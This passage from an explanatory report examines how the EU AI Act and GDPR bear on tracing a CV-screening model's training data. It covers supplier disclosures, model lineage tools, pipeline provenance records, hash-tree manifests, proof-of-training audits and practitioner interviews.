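A system that keeps learning after release is the most difficult of the three. Suppose the screener updates itself every night from the interviews recruiters granted that day. Recruiters call the top scorers first, so the screener's scores influence the outcomes it learns from. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to check for bias, especially where there are feedback loops like this one.

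A screener that learns nightly does not necessarily need a new conformity assessment. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Annex IV accordingly has a place for changes that the provider determined in advance. If the company has described the nightly updates there and the screener stays within those limits, it can keep learning without a new assessment.

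The duties on data fit this arrangement badly. Article 17's clause on data management covers operations performed "before" the system goes on the market, which leaves out everything the screener learns afterwards. Article 11 still obliges the company to keep its documentation up to date, but the company might do so with the line "interview decisions from all customers since launch". That line describes the dataset fairly, but an investigator could not use it to work out what the screener had learned by the night before it gave the man 31. The investigator would need a running log of the decisions the screener had learned from. The logs of the system in use would then also be a record of its training data. This is the one situation where merging Article 12 with the data duties is nearly right.

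### Which of the five links the Act demands

The Act explicitly requires the provider to link each dataset to its sources, through Article 10(2)(b) and the datasheets. It only implicitly requires the provider to link the system to its dataset versions. The documentation must identify the system's version, describe the training datasets used, and stay up to date, and authorities may inspect the data used for development. A provider can't meet all of these requirements if it can't tell which files it used to train the current release. No provision requires a manifest or a hash, so the provider could comply with a carefully labelled folder.

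None of these provisions requires the company to find a given person's record, to test whether the model's parameters hold information about her, or to work out which training examples lowered a score.

Two of the Act's requirements come close to covering individual records. Article 12(3) requires certain face recognition and other remote biometric systems to log the input behind each match and the reference database they searched. These logs trace a search to one person's image, but the image is in the database the system searches in use, not in its training data. The Act also requires datasets to be as free of errors as possible, which may mean correcting individual rows, but a company can do that without recording whose rows they are.

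An inspector with full access could open the 2019 applicant's CV if the company still had it. But the inspector would need an index of the people in the training set to find it among a million others, and the AI Act does not require the company to make one.

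## High-risk systems built on another company's model

The screening company can describe most of the million records it collected or bought, but not the text its supplier used to train the language model. The supplier delivered only the finished parameters. The screening company then trained the model a little further on its own CVs so that it would handle job titles and abbreviations. Engineers call the first stage pre-training and the second fine-tuning.

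Both stages affect the score. If the pre-training text mostly describes engineers as men, the model may treat a woman's engineering CV less favourably even before it is trained on data from the 40 employers. The text may also contain personal data, such as an old CV that the 2019 applicant posted online. Tracing the screener only to the company's million records would reveal neither problem.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the firms in such a supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The screening company is both a fine-tuner and an integrator. As the screener's provider, it must also meet the obligations for a high-risk system, although it knows much less about the model's pre-training than its supplier does.

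### What the supplier must disclose

Point 2(a) of Annex IV, in the European Commission's text, requires the technical documentation to explain how the company building the high-risk system used, integrated or modified any "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". The company can do so by naming the language model and its version and describing the fine-tuning. Point 2(a) does not mention the data on which the third party trained its model.

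A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model depends on that supplier for information about the model. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to give documentation to firms that want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations.

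Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum information that a model's supplier must give to customers who build on it. Most of this is practical, such as the model's licence, its size and the inputs it accepts. The supplier must also describe the training data, including their type, their provenance and how it curated them. A description such as "public web pages, licensed news archives and synthetic text, filtered for quality" might be enough. Annex XI requires the supplier to keep a fuller account, including how it selected the data and looked for bias, but it must provide that account to the AI Office and national authorities, not to its customers.

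The company can ask for more in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, as the European Commission's *Article 25* shows. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that lawmakers wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The European Union's amending Regulation sets the same maximum fines for these breaches as for breaches of the data rules.

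The agreement must specify the information and help that the company needs "to fully comply" with the Act, but the Act doesn't list what that includes. Schnurr (2026) suggests some examples in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. A supplier could help with Article 10 by describing the type and general content of its data, its quality checks and any correction of bias. It could add any records it has of what the datasets contain, known gaps and the results of bias tests.

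Schnurr's list doesn't include where the data came from. Elsewhere in the paper, Schnurr says that data sourcing may be too sensitive to share with a customer, and suggests that suppliers could show such information to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no stand-alone legal basis for either route. A supplier still couldn't withhold everything about its sources, because Annex XII includes provenance. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though the views are Schnurr's own.

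It is unclear how far trade secrets limit the agreement. Article 25(5) expressly protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, but does not mention paragraph 4. Schnurr relies on Recital 88, which says suppliers should share information without compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets. A recital can help a court interpret an article but does not itself create a rule, so a supplier that refuses to answer any question about its data would be taking a risk.

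### When there is no contract

Companies often rent a language model through a cloud service and have no contract with its developer. Schnurr would therefore have information pass along existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud service and then to the screening company. Only a supplier with a direct contract about the high-risk system would owe duties under Article 25(4). This is more practical than requiring the company to track down every firm behind its product. But the company would learn only what the cloud service had obtained from the developer, and the article barely covers what the developer and the cloud service owe each other.

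Training data is even harder to trace when anyone can download the model. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a developer who posts such a model online to make a written agreement with a screening company it has never heard of. But Article 53(2) frees most open-source developers from providing the Annex XII documentation. Schnurr's approach would resolve this conflict, since a standard download licence is hardly a contract about a particular high-risk system, but it would also leave the screening company with nobody to ask about the training data.

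An employer who instructs a general chatbot to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given an existing AI system a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's maker must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. The maker doesn't have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

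Many makers would like to rely on their terms of service to rule out high-risk uses. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, a blanket ban on such uses would not keep a system out of the high-risk class if its maker's marketing or examples made those uses reasonably foreseeable. The draft is about classification, so it does not directly decide when a supplier may refuse to cooperate, but it suggests that the Commission would look at the maker's conduct as well as its terms.

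### The public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, include data protection among those rights.

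Providers must follow the template in the European Commission's July 2025 *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The template covers public datasets, data from other companies, content collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data. Providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. Large providers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them.

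Developers give the amount of text in one of three broad size bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

Suppose the 2019 applicant once posted her CV on a big job board. She might find the board's domain in the summary for the screener's language model, but she could not tell whether the developer collected her page. If she posted the CV on her own small website, the domain would probably be missing from the summary even if the developer had copied the whole site. A newspaper looking for its own domain would find the summary more useful. The screening company could copy the main sources into its file, but it would still not know how the text portrays women engineers.

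### Does Article 10 cover the pre-training text?

The amended Article 10(1) applies to high-risk systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data". Providers must develop these systems from datasets that meet the article's quality criteria. The article does not specify who must have done the training, so lawyers can read it in two ways.

Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which supports a broad reading. The language model's parameters are part of the screener, and most of what they encode comes from pre-training. The definition doesn't limit who did the fitting or when. A narrower rule would also reward ignorance, because a company that pre-trained its own model would have to examine the text for bias, while a competitor that bought an equally biased model would not.

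The structure of the Act favours a narrow reading. The screener did not exist when the supplier trained its model. The Act also has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with lighter duties on data. Article 10 requires data to be representative enough for the system's purpose, which makes sense for job applications but is an odd test for web pages gathered to teach a model language. Annex IV covers pre-trained components in a separate point and does not require a datasheet for them.

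Article 25(4) entitles the company to the information it needs to comply, so if Article 10 covers the pre-training text, the supplier has to help. This weakens one possible argument for the narrow reading, that the company can't examine text it has no right to see. Because the supplier's duty depends on what Article 10 covers, its reluctance to help can't settle whether the pre-training text is included.

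The choice matters most for a competitor that does no training. It might instruct a bought model to score each CV from 0 to 100. Under Article 10(6), a provider that develops a high-risk system without model training must meet the data requirements only for its testing datasets. On the narrow reading, this competitor would have no training data to document, although its product does the same job as the screener.

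The narrow reading is probably easier to apply, but relying on it completely would be unwise. The company could record what the supplier says about the pre-training text, note what that account leaves out, and test the finished screener for bias that the company's own CVs do not explain. These steps would serve the purpose of Article 10 reasonably well, though an inspector who took the broad reading could still find them insufficient.

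The guidance the Commission had issued by July 2026 does not answer the question. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidelines of May deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance will follow. In July, the law firm Paul, Weiss still expected separate guidelines on the supply chain in the second or third quarter of the year. The Commission also plans joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) on how the Act fits with data protection law (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 10 and 25.

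### How an authority can get the missing information

Unlike the company, a market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the language model. Suppose the authority investigates the screener for discrimination, finds nothing in the company's records to explain the scores, and suspects the model. It must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. If these fail and it can't finish its investigation as a result, Article 75 of the AI Act allows it to send the AI Office a reasoned request.

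The AI Office must then supply the relevant information within 30 days. The AI Office decides what is relevant, so the authority might receive the supplier's bias tests and a description of its data sources, but no pre-training text. The 2026 amendment rewrote much of Article 75 but did not change this procedure, which is in paragraph 3.

The authority must keep what it receives confidential, so it could conclude that the screener breaks the law partly because of facts about the language model that the company has never been able to check. The company would then have to defend a product whose faults its supplier understands better. This is a good reason to negotiate the written agreement before launch.

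If employers can use a general-purpose system directly for hiring and a national authority has sufficient reason to think the system breaks the rules, the authority must work with the AI Office to evaluate it.

### If the supplier trained its model unlawfully

The AI Act's disclosure rules do not settle whether the company may use a model whose maker broke the GDPR. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, considered this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte*, from the French authority CNIL, notes the Opinion's conclusion that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise that data. If a model is truly anonymous, a GDPR breach during its training does not by itself make later use unlawful.

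If the model does contain personal data, the company can't assume that any infringement concerns only the supplier. Under the Opinion, a controller that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The company should look at the source of the data, including whether they came from a data breach, and at whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

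How thorough the assessment must be depends partly on the risk that using the model creates for the people whose data the developer trained it on. The screening company may need a less thorough assessment because its product gives recruiters a number and no generated text, so they have little chance of extracting a stranger's address from it. A chatbot built on the same model would need closer checks. The company must separately assess the risk to the applicants being scored.

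The company could read the public summary, search for rulings against the supplier, ask the supplier about its sources and keep the answers. These checks would not prove that every page in the pre-training text was lawful, and the Opinion does not require such proof. However, they work best after someone else has discovered the breach. If an authority rules against the supplier a year after the screener goes on sale, the company will have to reconsider whether it can keep using the model.

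If a high-risk system processes personal data, the provider's declaration of conformity under the AI Act must state that the system complies with the GDPR. According to the Opinion, data protection authorities may take this statement into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### Following a model's family tree

The supplier may have built its model from someone else's. This is common with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, change and republish. Many developers share them on Hugging Face, a platform that held about two million models in September 2025.

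In November 2025, CNIL released Genmod, a tool that shows which models a chosen model was derived from and which models were derived from it. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) explains why a data protection authority would want this. If someone trains a model on a dataset containing personal data, models derived from it are likely to contain those data too, as are any models derived from those.

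Genmod's documentation describes four ways to derive one model from another:

- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, as the screening company did with its CVs.
- Quantisation rounds the parameters to less precise numbers, for example from 32 bits to 16, so that the model takes up less memory.
- An adapter adjusts a model with little computing power, usually by a method called low-rank adaptation.
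- Merging combines the parameters of several models. In CNIL's example, a developer replaces the twelfth layer of model A with the average of the twelfth layers of A and B.

Low-rank adaptation leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of parameters in the original model, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B only eight columns wide and A only eight rows high, the two hold 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. A developer can publish B and A alone, but nobody can use them without the original model.

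These differences affect what an investigator can infer from a family link. Quantisation adds no data and changes each parameter only slightly, so whatever the parent memorised will probably survive. Fine-tuning may overwrite some of it and add personal data from the new dataset. A merged model may inherit memorised data from each of its parents. The tree therefore shows which models might contain someone's data, but an investigator would have to test each model to find out whether it does.

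CNIL's *AI* (2026) describes the August 2026 version, which updates its family tree every week from public data on Hugging Face. A search through all generations takes about twenty seconds. But the tool can't follow a link that is missing from those data, as when a developer publishes a fine-tuned model without naming its parent or dataset.

The screening company could use Genmod to check the ancestry of an open-weight model before building on it. If the 2019 applicant learned that a public model had memorised her old CV, she could use Genmod to look for other public models derived from it. The search would not lead her to the screening company, because the company never published its fine-tuned version.

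## How provenance is recorded in a machine-learning pipeline

To show which CVs were used to train the current release of the screener and which employer supplied each one, the screening company needs records from every step, from a file's arrival to the end of training. Engineers call this sequence a pipeline.

### From an employer's file to a trained model

The company's pipeline has six steps.

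| Step | What the company does | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Receives files from its 41 suppliers | Supplier, date, contract, original purpose, and a hash of the untouched file |
| Deduplication | Removes repeated CVs | The matching rule, and which record replaced which |
| Labelling | Gives each record an outcome, such as "interviewed" | Where the outcome came from, and the rule that converted it |
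| Feature computation | Turns each CV into numbers | The version of the code and of any model or reference table it used |
| Snapshot | Freezes the finished dataset | A manifest with a hash of every record |
| Training run | Fits the model | The snapshot's hash, the code, settings, random seeds and software versions, and a hash of the finished model |

If an engineer loads every supplier's file into one shared table at ingestion, only a supplier column separates the hospital group's applicants from other suppliers' applicants. Anyone who copies the table without that column loses the link to the source. It is safer to give each record an identifier on arrival and keep it through every later step.

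Deduplication can destroy information that looks redundant. Suppose a man sent the same CV to two employers and only one interviewed him. If the company building the model matches records by CV text and keeps one copy, it also chooses which employer's decision the model will learn from. The remaining row has two sources, but a simple script will record only one. If the other employer later withdraws its data, a search for that employer's name will miss the row.

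Labelling is difficult because the employers record interviews differently. One writes "invited", another writes "phone screen", and a third records only the date of hiring. Someone at the company decides what counts as an interview. That decision may be recorded only in a few lines of code, which an inspector looking for discrimination would want to see first.

Features are the numbers that a model takes as input, such as years of experience. Some depend on other people's records. If the company compares each applicant's experience with the average for the same job title, every CV slightly changes the features of other applicants, and deleting its row later does not undo this. Features also depend on the language model that interprets the CV text. If the company replaces that model without recording the change, it can no longer reproduce the old numbers.

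Saving a snapshot of the training data matters because training programs often read from a live table. A query for all applications with a known outcome will return more rows on Tuesday than on Monday, so a saved query is not enough to preserve the dataset used for training.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists much the same items for the training run as the last row of the table, and adds the type of processor and the start and end times. The link between a model and the record of its training run is often lost after training has finished. For example, an engineer trains fifty versions, picks the best one and copies it to a server under the name "final". The records of all fifty runs still exist, but unless each one includes a hash of the model file from that run, nothing shows which run produced the model on sale.

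### What the tools record

Datasheets are the part of the record that people read. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues) proposed them as a set of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and maintenance. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) describes those questions as a de facto standard and builds on them with three templates for the AI Act, covering data, models and applications. Each document refers to the others instead of repeating them. The screener's document would name the scoring model, and the model's document would name the dataset. *TechOps* also recommends freezing each version of a document so that a reader can see what the company knew at the time.

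Templates for documenting datasets, models and AI systems have been tried on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human silhouettes in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. These examples suggest that the templates are usable, but people still have to fill most of them in, and a datasheet can easily become outdated when the data changes.

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, expresses provenance as a graph that software can search. It has three types of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a model. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a training run. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. Part of the screener's history would look like this, with PROV's own names for the relations:

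| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model 3.2 (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Training run 118 (activity) |
| Training run 118 (activity) | wasAssociatedWith | Data science team (agent) |
| Training run 118 (activity) | used | September snapshot (entity) |
| September snapshot (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Cleaning job 57 (activity) |
| Cleaning job 57 (activity) | used | Hospital file (entity) |
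| Cleaning job 57 (activity) | used | Broker file (entity) |
| Hospital file (entity) | wasAttributedTo | Hospital group (agent) |
| Broker file (entity) | wasAttributedTo | Data broker (agent) |

An inspector can trace the scoring model to the hospital group in five steps: training run, snapshot, cleaning job, hospital file, hospital group. Searching in the other direction, the company can find every release that depended on the hospital's file. The graph also shows the gap in the broker's data. The broker must have derived its file from something, and PROV's wasDerivedFrom relation can record that link, but the company has no source to enter.

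This graph tracks whole files, so it shows that the cleaning job read the hospital's file but not which of the 20,000 applications the job kept. To find that out, the company needs the identifiers it assigned to the applications when they arrived.

Data-versioning tools can help engineers recover earlier data after a file is overwritten. Programmers usually track changes to code with Git, which handles very large files poorly. A tool such as DVC stores the data elsewhere and puts a small text file containing the data's hash into Git. An engineer who returns to an earlier version of the code also gets the hash of the data used with it, and can fetch the matching files if the company has kept them. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases record each training run's settings, results and output files.

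Pocock warns that trackers added on top of a machine-learning library may miss some of what a program does with its data. His library, Tribuo, therefore writes the provenance record itself and stores it inside the model. The record has two parts. The first covers the data source's location and hash, the number of examples and every transformation. The second covers the training algorithm, its settings and its random seeds. A developer can extract the settings to repeat the run. If the record would reveal trade secrets to customers, the developer can replace it with a hash that points to an entry in a private database.

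Tribuo stores a model's provenance record in the same file as the model, so nobody can confuse it with another model's record. But the record starts only when Tribuo loads the data. If a company removed duplicates in a different program, Tribuo would record the hash of the cleaned file but not the cleaning.

Croissant, released in 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format for describing datasets that pass between organisations. A dataset's owner publishes a small machine-readable file listing the data files and their hashes, the meaning of each column, the creator and the licence. If all 40 employers sent such a file with their applications, the company could fill in much of its ingestion record automatically. The broker could also send one but leave the source field blank.

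These tools overlap, and none of them covers the whole pipeline. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) argued that there were many partial solutions but no complete system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, September 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, still described work on a standard machine-readable format for data provenance as unfinished.

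### A manifest for a million CVs

The manifest for the September snapshot has one line per record, with its identifier, supplier and hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, so a million hashes take up 32 MB. An inspector with access to the CVs could recompute every hash and compare the results with the manifest within minutes.

To prove something about one CV without handing over the whole list, the company can arrange the hashes in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, which halves their number, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. For four CVs with hashes h₁ to h₄, and H as the hash function:

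h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that the third CV is in the tree, the company supplies h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone who has that CV can compute h₃, combine it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and check that combining h₁₂ with h₃₄ gives the root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

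If the company deposits the root with a notary on the day of training, any later addition, removal or alteration of a CV in the list will produce a root that doesn't match the deposited one. The proof then shows that a particular file was in the list on that day, but not that the company trained on the list. The company could have left the broker's profiles out of the list and trained on them anyway. A matching hash also doesn't show that a CV was accurate or that the company obtained it lawfully.

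The hashes also have to match exactly. If the woman who applied in 2019 hashed the CV on her laptop, she would almost certainly get a different hash from the company's, because the company removed photographs and may have changed the file in other ways. A company that sorts its hashes before building the tree can also prove that a hash is absent, by showing the two adjacent hashes it would fall between. But this would prove only that the version she hashed is not on the list.

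Hashing alone doesn't hide whose CV a hash came from, since anyone with an exact copy of the CV as the company stored it can compute the hash and search the manifest for it. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it. The hash also stays in the manifest after the company deletes the CV, which raises a separate question under the GDPR.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger with a tree whose root covers the documents' identifiers. If those identifiers were only row numbers, someone could rewrite a document's text without changing the root. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the ledger adds the identifiers of the documents used and a commitment to the model's parameters (a short code that works like a hash). This connects the data to the model more closely than a manifest does, but the paper acknowledges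 that checking the ledger does not show that the training happened as recorded.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes that developers sign their claims about a training run and tie them to the hash of the released model. An employer could then confirm that the claims belong to the file it received and that the developer made them. The signature would not show whether the claims are true, but if they were false, the signed record might help the employer in court.

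### Why the parameters can't settle the matter

An inspector who distrusts the company's records cannot work out the training data from the model itself, because different data can produce the same parameters. Each training step changes the parameters by the average effect of a small batch of records. Two CVs that would raise a parameter by 2 and 4 have the same average effect as two others that would raise it by 1 and 5. Matching the averages for many parameters at once is much harder, but a near match may be close enough to deceive the inspector.

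Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that for standard models and datasets, a training step that used a given record can be closely reproduced without it. They sampled many alternative batches that left out the record and chose the one that best matched the original step. A company could therefore take an accurate training log, replace every batch that contained the 2019 applicant's CV, and present a log that omits her CV but leads to the same model. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a company can't prove from a model's parameters that it left a record out. It can only show that it followed a process outsiders can audit.

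A forged log leaves small errors because the substitute batches don't reproduce each step exactly. An inspector who repeats the steps will see these errors, but has to allow for some error even in a genuine log. Computers round numbers, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two runs of the same step can differ slightly.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured forgers' errors and honest errors on four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. At standard precision, the forgers' errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones when the forgers had to replace a whole batch. When they replaced only one record in a large batch, some forgeries had errors only about ten times larger than the honest ones. At one of the lower precisions common in modern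 training, a few were indistinguishable from honest noise.

This makes Thudi's result less alarming for large substitutions. The company could hardly hide 200,000 broker profiles from an inspector who repeated its training steps. Hiding one woman's CV would be much easier, but the company would have to replace it convincingly every time it came up in training, and existing methods can't do that reliably.

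Choosing how much error to allow is also difficult. In one test, repeating a run on the same type of processor gave errors of about 0.00000001, but the errors were up to 0.000001 when the original run had used a different type. An inspector who set the limit by the first figure would wrongly accuse an honest company that had used a different processor.

### Making a training claim checkable

The simplest check is to repeat the training in full. This may be practical for the screener's scoring model, which is small. For a large language model, it would take as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for checks that need less.

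Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure a developer can use to convince an outsider of what data produced a model. In their procedure, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). The outsider then applies three main checks.

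One check ties the training run to the dataset. Training starts from random parameters and takes the records in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Here d₁ to dₙ are the records and r is a random number that the developer chooses. Changing one comma in one CV changes the seed, and so the order of all million records. A developer who later wants to claim to have used a different dataset would have to find one whose order fits the checkpoints, and there is no known efficient way to do this.

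Another check uses the fact that a model does unusually well on the data it has just seen. The outsider takes a sample of records from each stretch of training and computes

memorisation of record d = average error on held-out records − error on d

If the developer trained on those records, this figure should peak at the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model, and saw this pattern in it and in models of up to a billion parameters. On a 1% sample of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

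Neither check exposes data that the developer never declared, because an outsider can't test records they don't know about. The remaining check is to repeat suspicious stretches of training and compare the results. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one of the 18 stretches. The memorisation test missed it, but the parameters had moved unusually far during that stretch, and retraining it confirmed the mismatch. A modest amount of extra data in only a few stretches could still go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check that keeps computation manageable will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few records.

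By late 2026, checks of this kind worked on larger models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer's software records a fingerprint of the parameters and a hash of the data at every update, then repeats a random 1% of updates to confirm the records. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer with this system. It almost always detected added, removed or swapped data when the amount was large enough to corrupt a model deliberately, and it detected additions that the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues often missed. It can also be used to check whether the developer trained on a given record.

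That answer is only as reliable as the recording. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with a deliberately scrambled program running on its own computers. If the developer lied about a single update, a check that repeated 1% of the updates would probably miss it.

A related system deals with companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, as the screening company might do. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have the contractor seal its records before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. If the contractor cheated on k of N steps and the auditor repeats s steps chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of the false steps is

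P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 steps and 10 repeated, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking a single false step and a 41% chance of picking at least one of ten. Xia and colleagues also repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got identical results down to the last bit. Under such conditions, a forger has no noise to hide in. Their prototype does not yet prove that each batch came from the client's dataset, which is the part that matters most for provenance.

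All of these methods require the auditor to see the data or the model, or to trust software on the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but such proofs are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps that takes under an hour would take two to four weeks to prove. Another system takes 17 to 31 seconds per step but uses several processors.

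The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which comes closest to what a regulator might want. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was trained on that dataset, and can then answer an auditor's questions about both without revealing either. The survey describes such proofs of training as early work. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it too computationally demanding to prove the full training of a large language model, and instead prove how a finished model performs on data that an auditor chooses. The screening company could use this to prove that its model scores men and women similarly on a set of test CVs, but not to prove which CVs the model learned from.

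An inspector under the AI Act has less need for such secrecy, since Article 74 gives inspectors access to the training data. Repeating a sample of training steps would take less computation and, for the screener, would probably be enough to detect large omissions. But it works only if the company saved its checkpoints, seeds and the order of its records, none of which the Act expressly requires.

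### What practitioners manage to record

Few companies seem close to this standard. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed fourteen people in the EU who build or check machine-learning systems in fields such as banking, health and transport. Practitioners described traceability as "partial at best". Teams kept their own logs, but these rarely linked the data that entered the model to its original source. A data scientist at a bank said that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean having to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools". One engineer's team drew lineage diagrams only after something had gone wrong.

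The practitioners had particular trouble with deletion. They could remove a person's data from the main table, but copies and traces remained in computed features, old datasets and intermediate files.

The practitioners' tools recorded what had changed between two versions of a model, but not why. If a team added a feature from a new data source, the tool recorded a new column, but not that the new data might have a different legal basis under the GDPR or a shorter permitted storage period. The practitioners wanted lineage tools that also show why the company is allowed to use each piece of data. PROV lets users attach their own attributes to any node, so the screening company could add the purpose, legal basis and deletion date to each supplier's file. Someone would still have to get these facts from the legal department, and the interviews suggest that the process often fails at this step.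 One practitioner said that the technical team and the lawyers had each thought the other was checking the procedures.

Wang and Groth also asked participants how they would handle a promising dataset of unclear origin, like the broker's profiles. Several said they would refuse it until someone had established how the data were collected. One said the team might try it anyway to see whether it improved the model. If it did, the company would have a commercial reason not to investigate the data's origin too closely.

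These findings show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are, because only fourteen people took part. The researchers found most participants through professional contacts and events, large companies are overrepresented, and four of the fourteen worked in compliance at audit firms. The researchers also relied on what participants told them and did not inspect any systems. Because they chose people who already had some experience with compliance, companies without such experience may well keep worse records.

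### Datasets that arrive without a history

Even a careful company depends on what its suppliers recorded. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of public AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. A second audit in 2024 added speech and video and covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the source material in widely used datasets came with a ban on commercial use.

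The gap between those two figures arises when people combine datasets and republish them. Longpre and colleagues describe collections of hundreds of smaller datasets, which often lose information about the originals because there is no standard place to record it. Each new publisher adds a licence, and a user who checks only the latest one will miss conditions that an earlier owner imposed.

More recent figures are less well supported. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that over half of Hugging Face repositories have incomplete documentation, but do not explain how they arrived at this figure.

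The audits mainly concern copyright licences and public datasets, so their percentages can't be applied to CVs that a company buys privately. But information gets lost in the same way. The broker may have bought some of its profiles from other brokers, who had copied them from job boards. The screening company's contract would then show that the broker agreed to sell the profiles, but not what the job boards had told the people who posted them.

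## Finding one person in the training data: GDPR rights

Suppose the woman who applied in 2019 sent her CV to the hospital group, which later passed it to the screening company. The AI Act does not require the company to know which of its million records is hers. The GDPR gives her rights over that record, but most of those rights are of little use unless somebody can find it.

| Right | GDPR article | What it means for her |
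|---|---|---|
| Information | 13 and 14 | Organisations must tell her, without being asked, that they use her CV and why |
| Access | 15 | On request, she gets a copy of her data and learns where they came from and who received them |
| Rectification | 16 | The company must correct a wrong entry |
| Erasure | 17 | The company must delete the record in certain cases, for instance if it used the record unlawfully |
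| Notice to recipients | 19 | The company must pass on a correction or deletion to whoever received the record |
| Objection | 21 | She can tell the company to stop using the record, for reasons to do with her own situation |

The company has a month to answer a request, or up to three months if requests are complex or numerous. She may have the same rights over the trained model if it still contains her data, but finding her data in a model is harder than finding a row in a table.

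### Telling people before they ask

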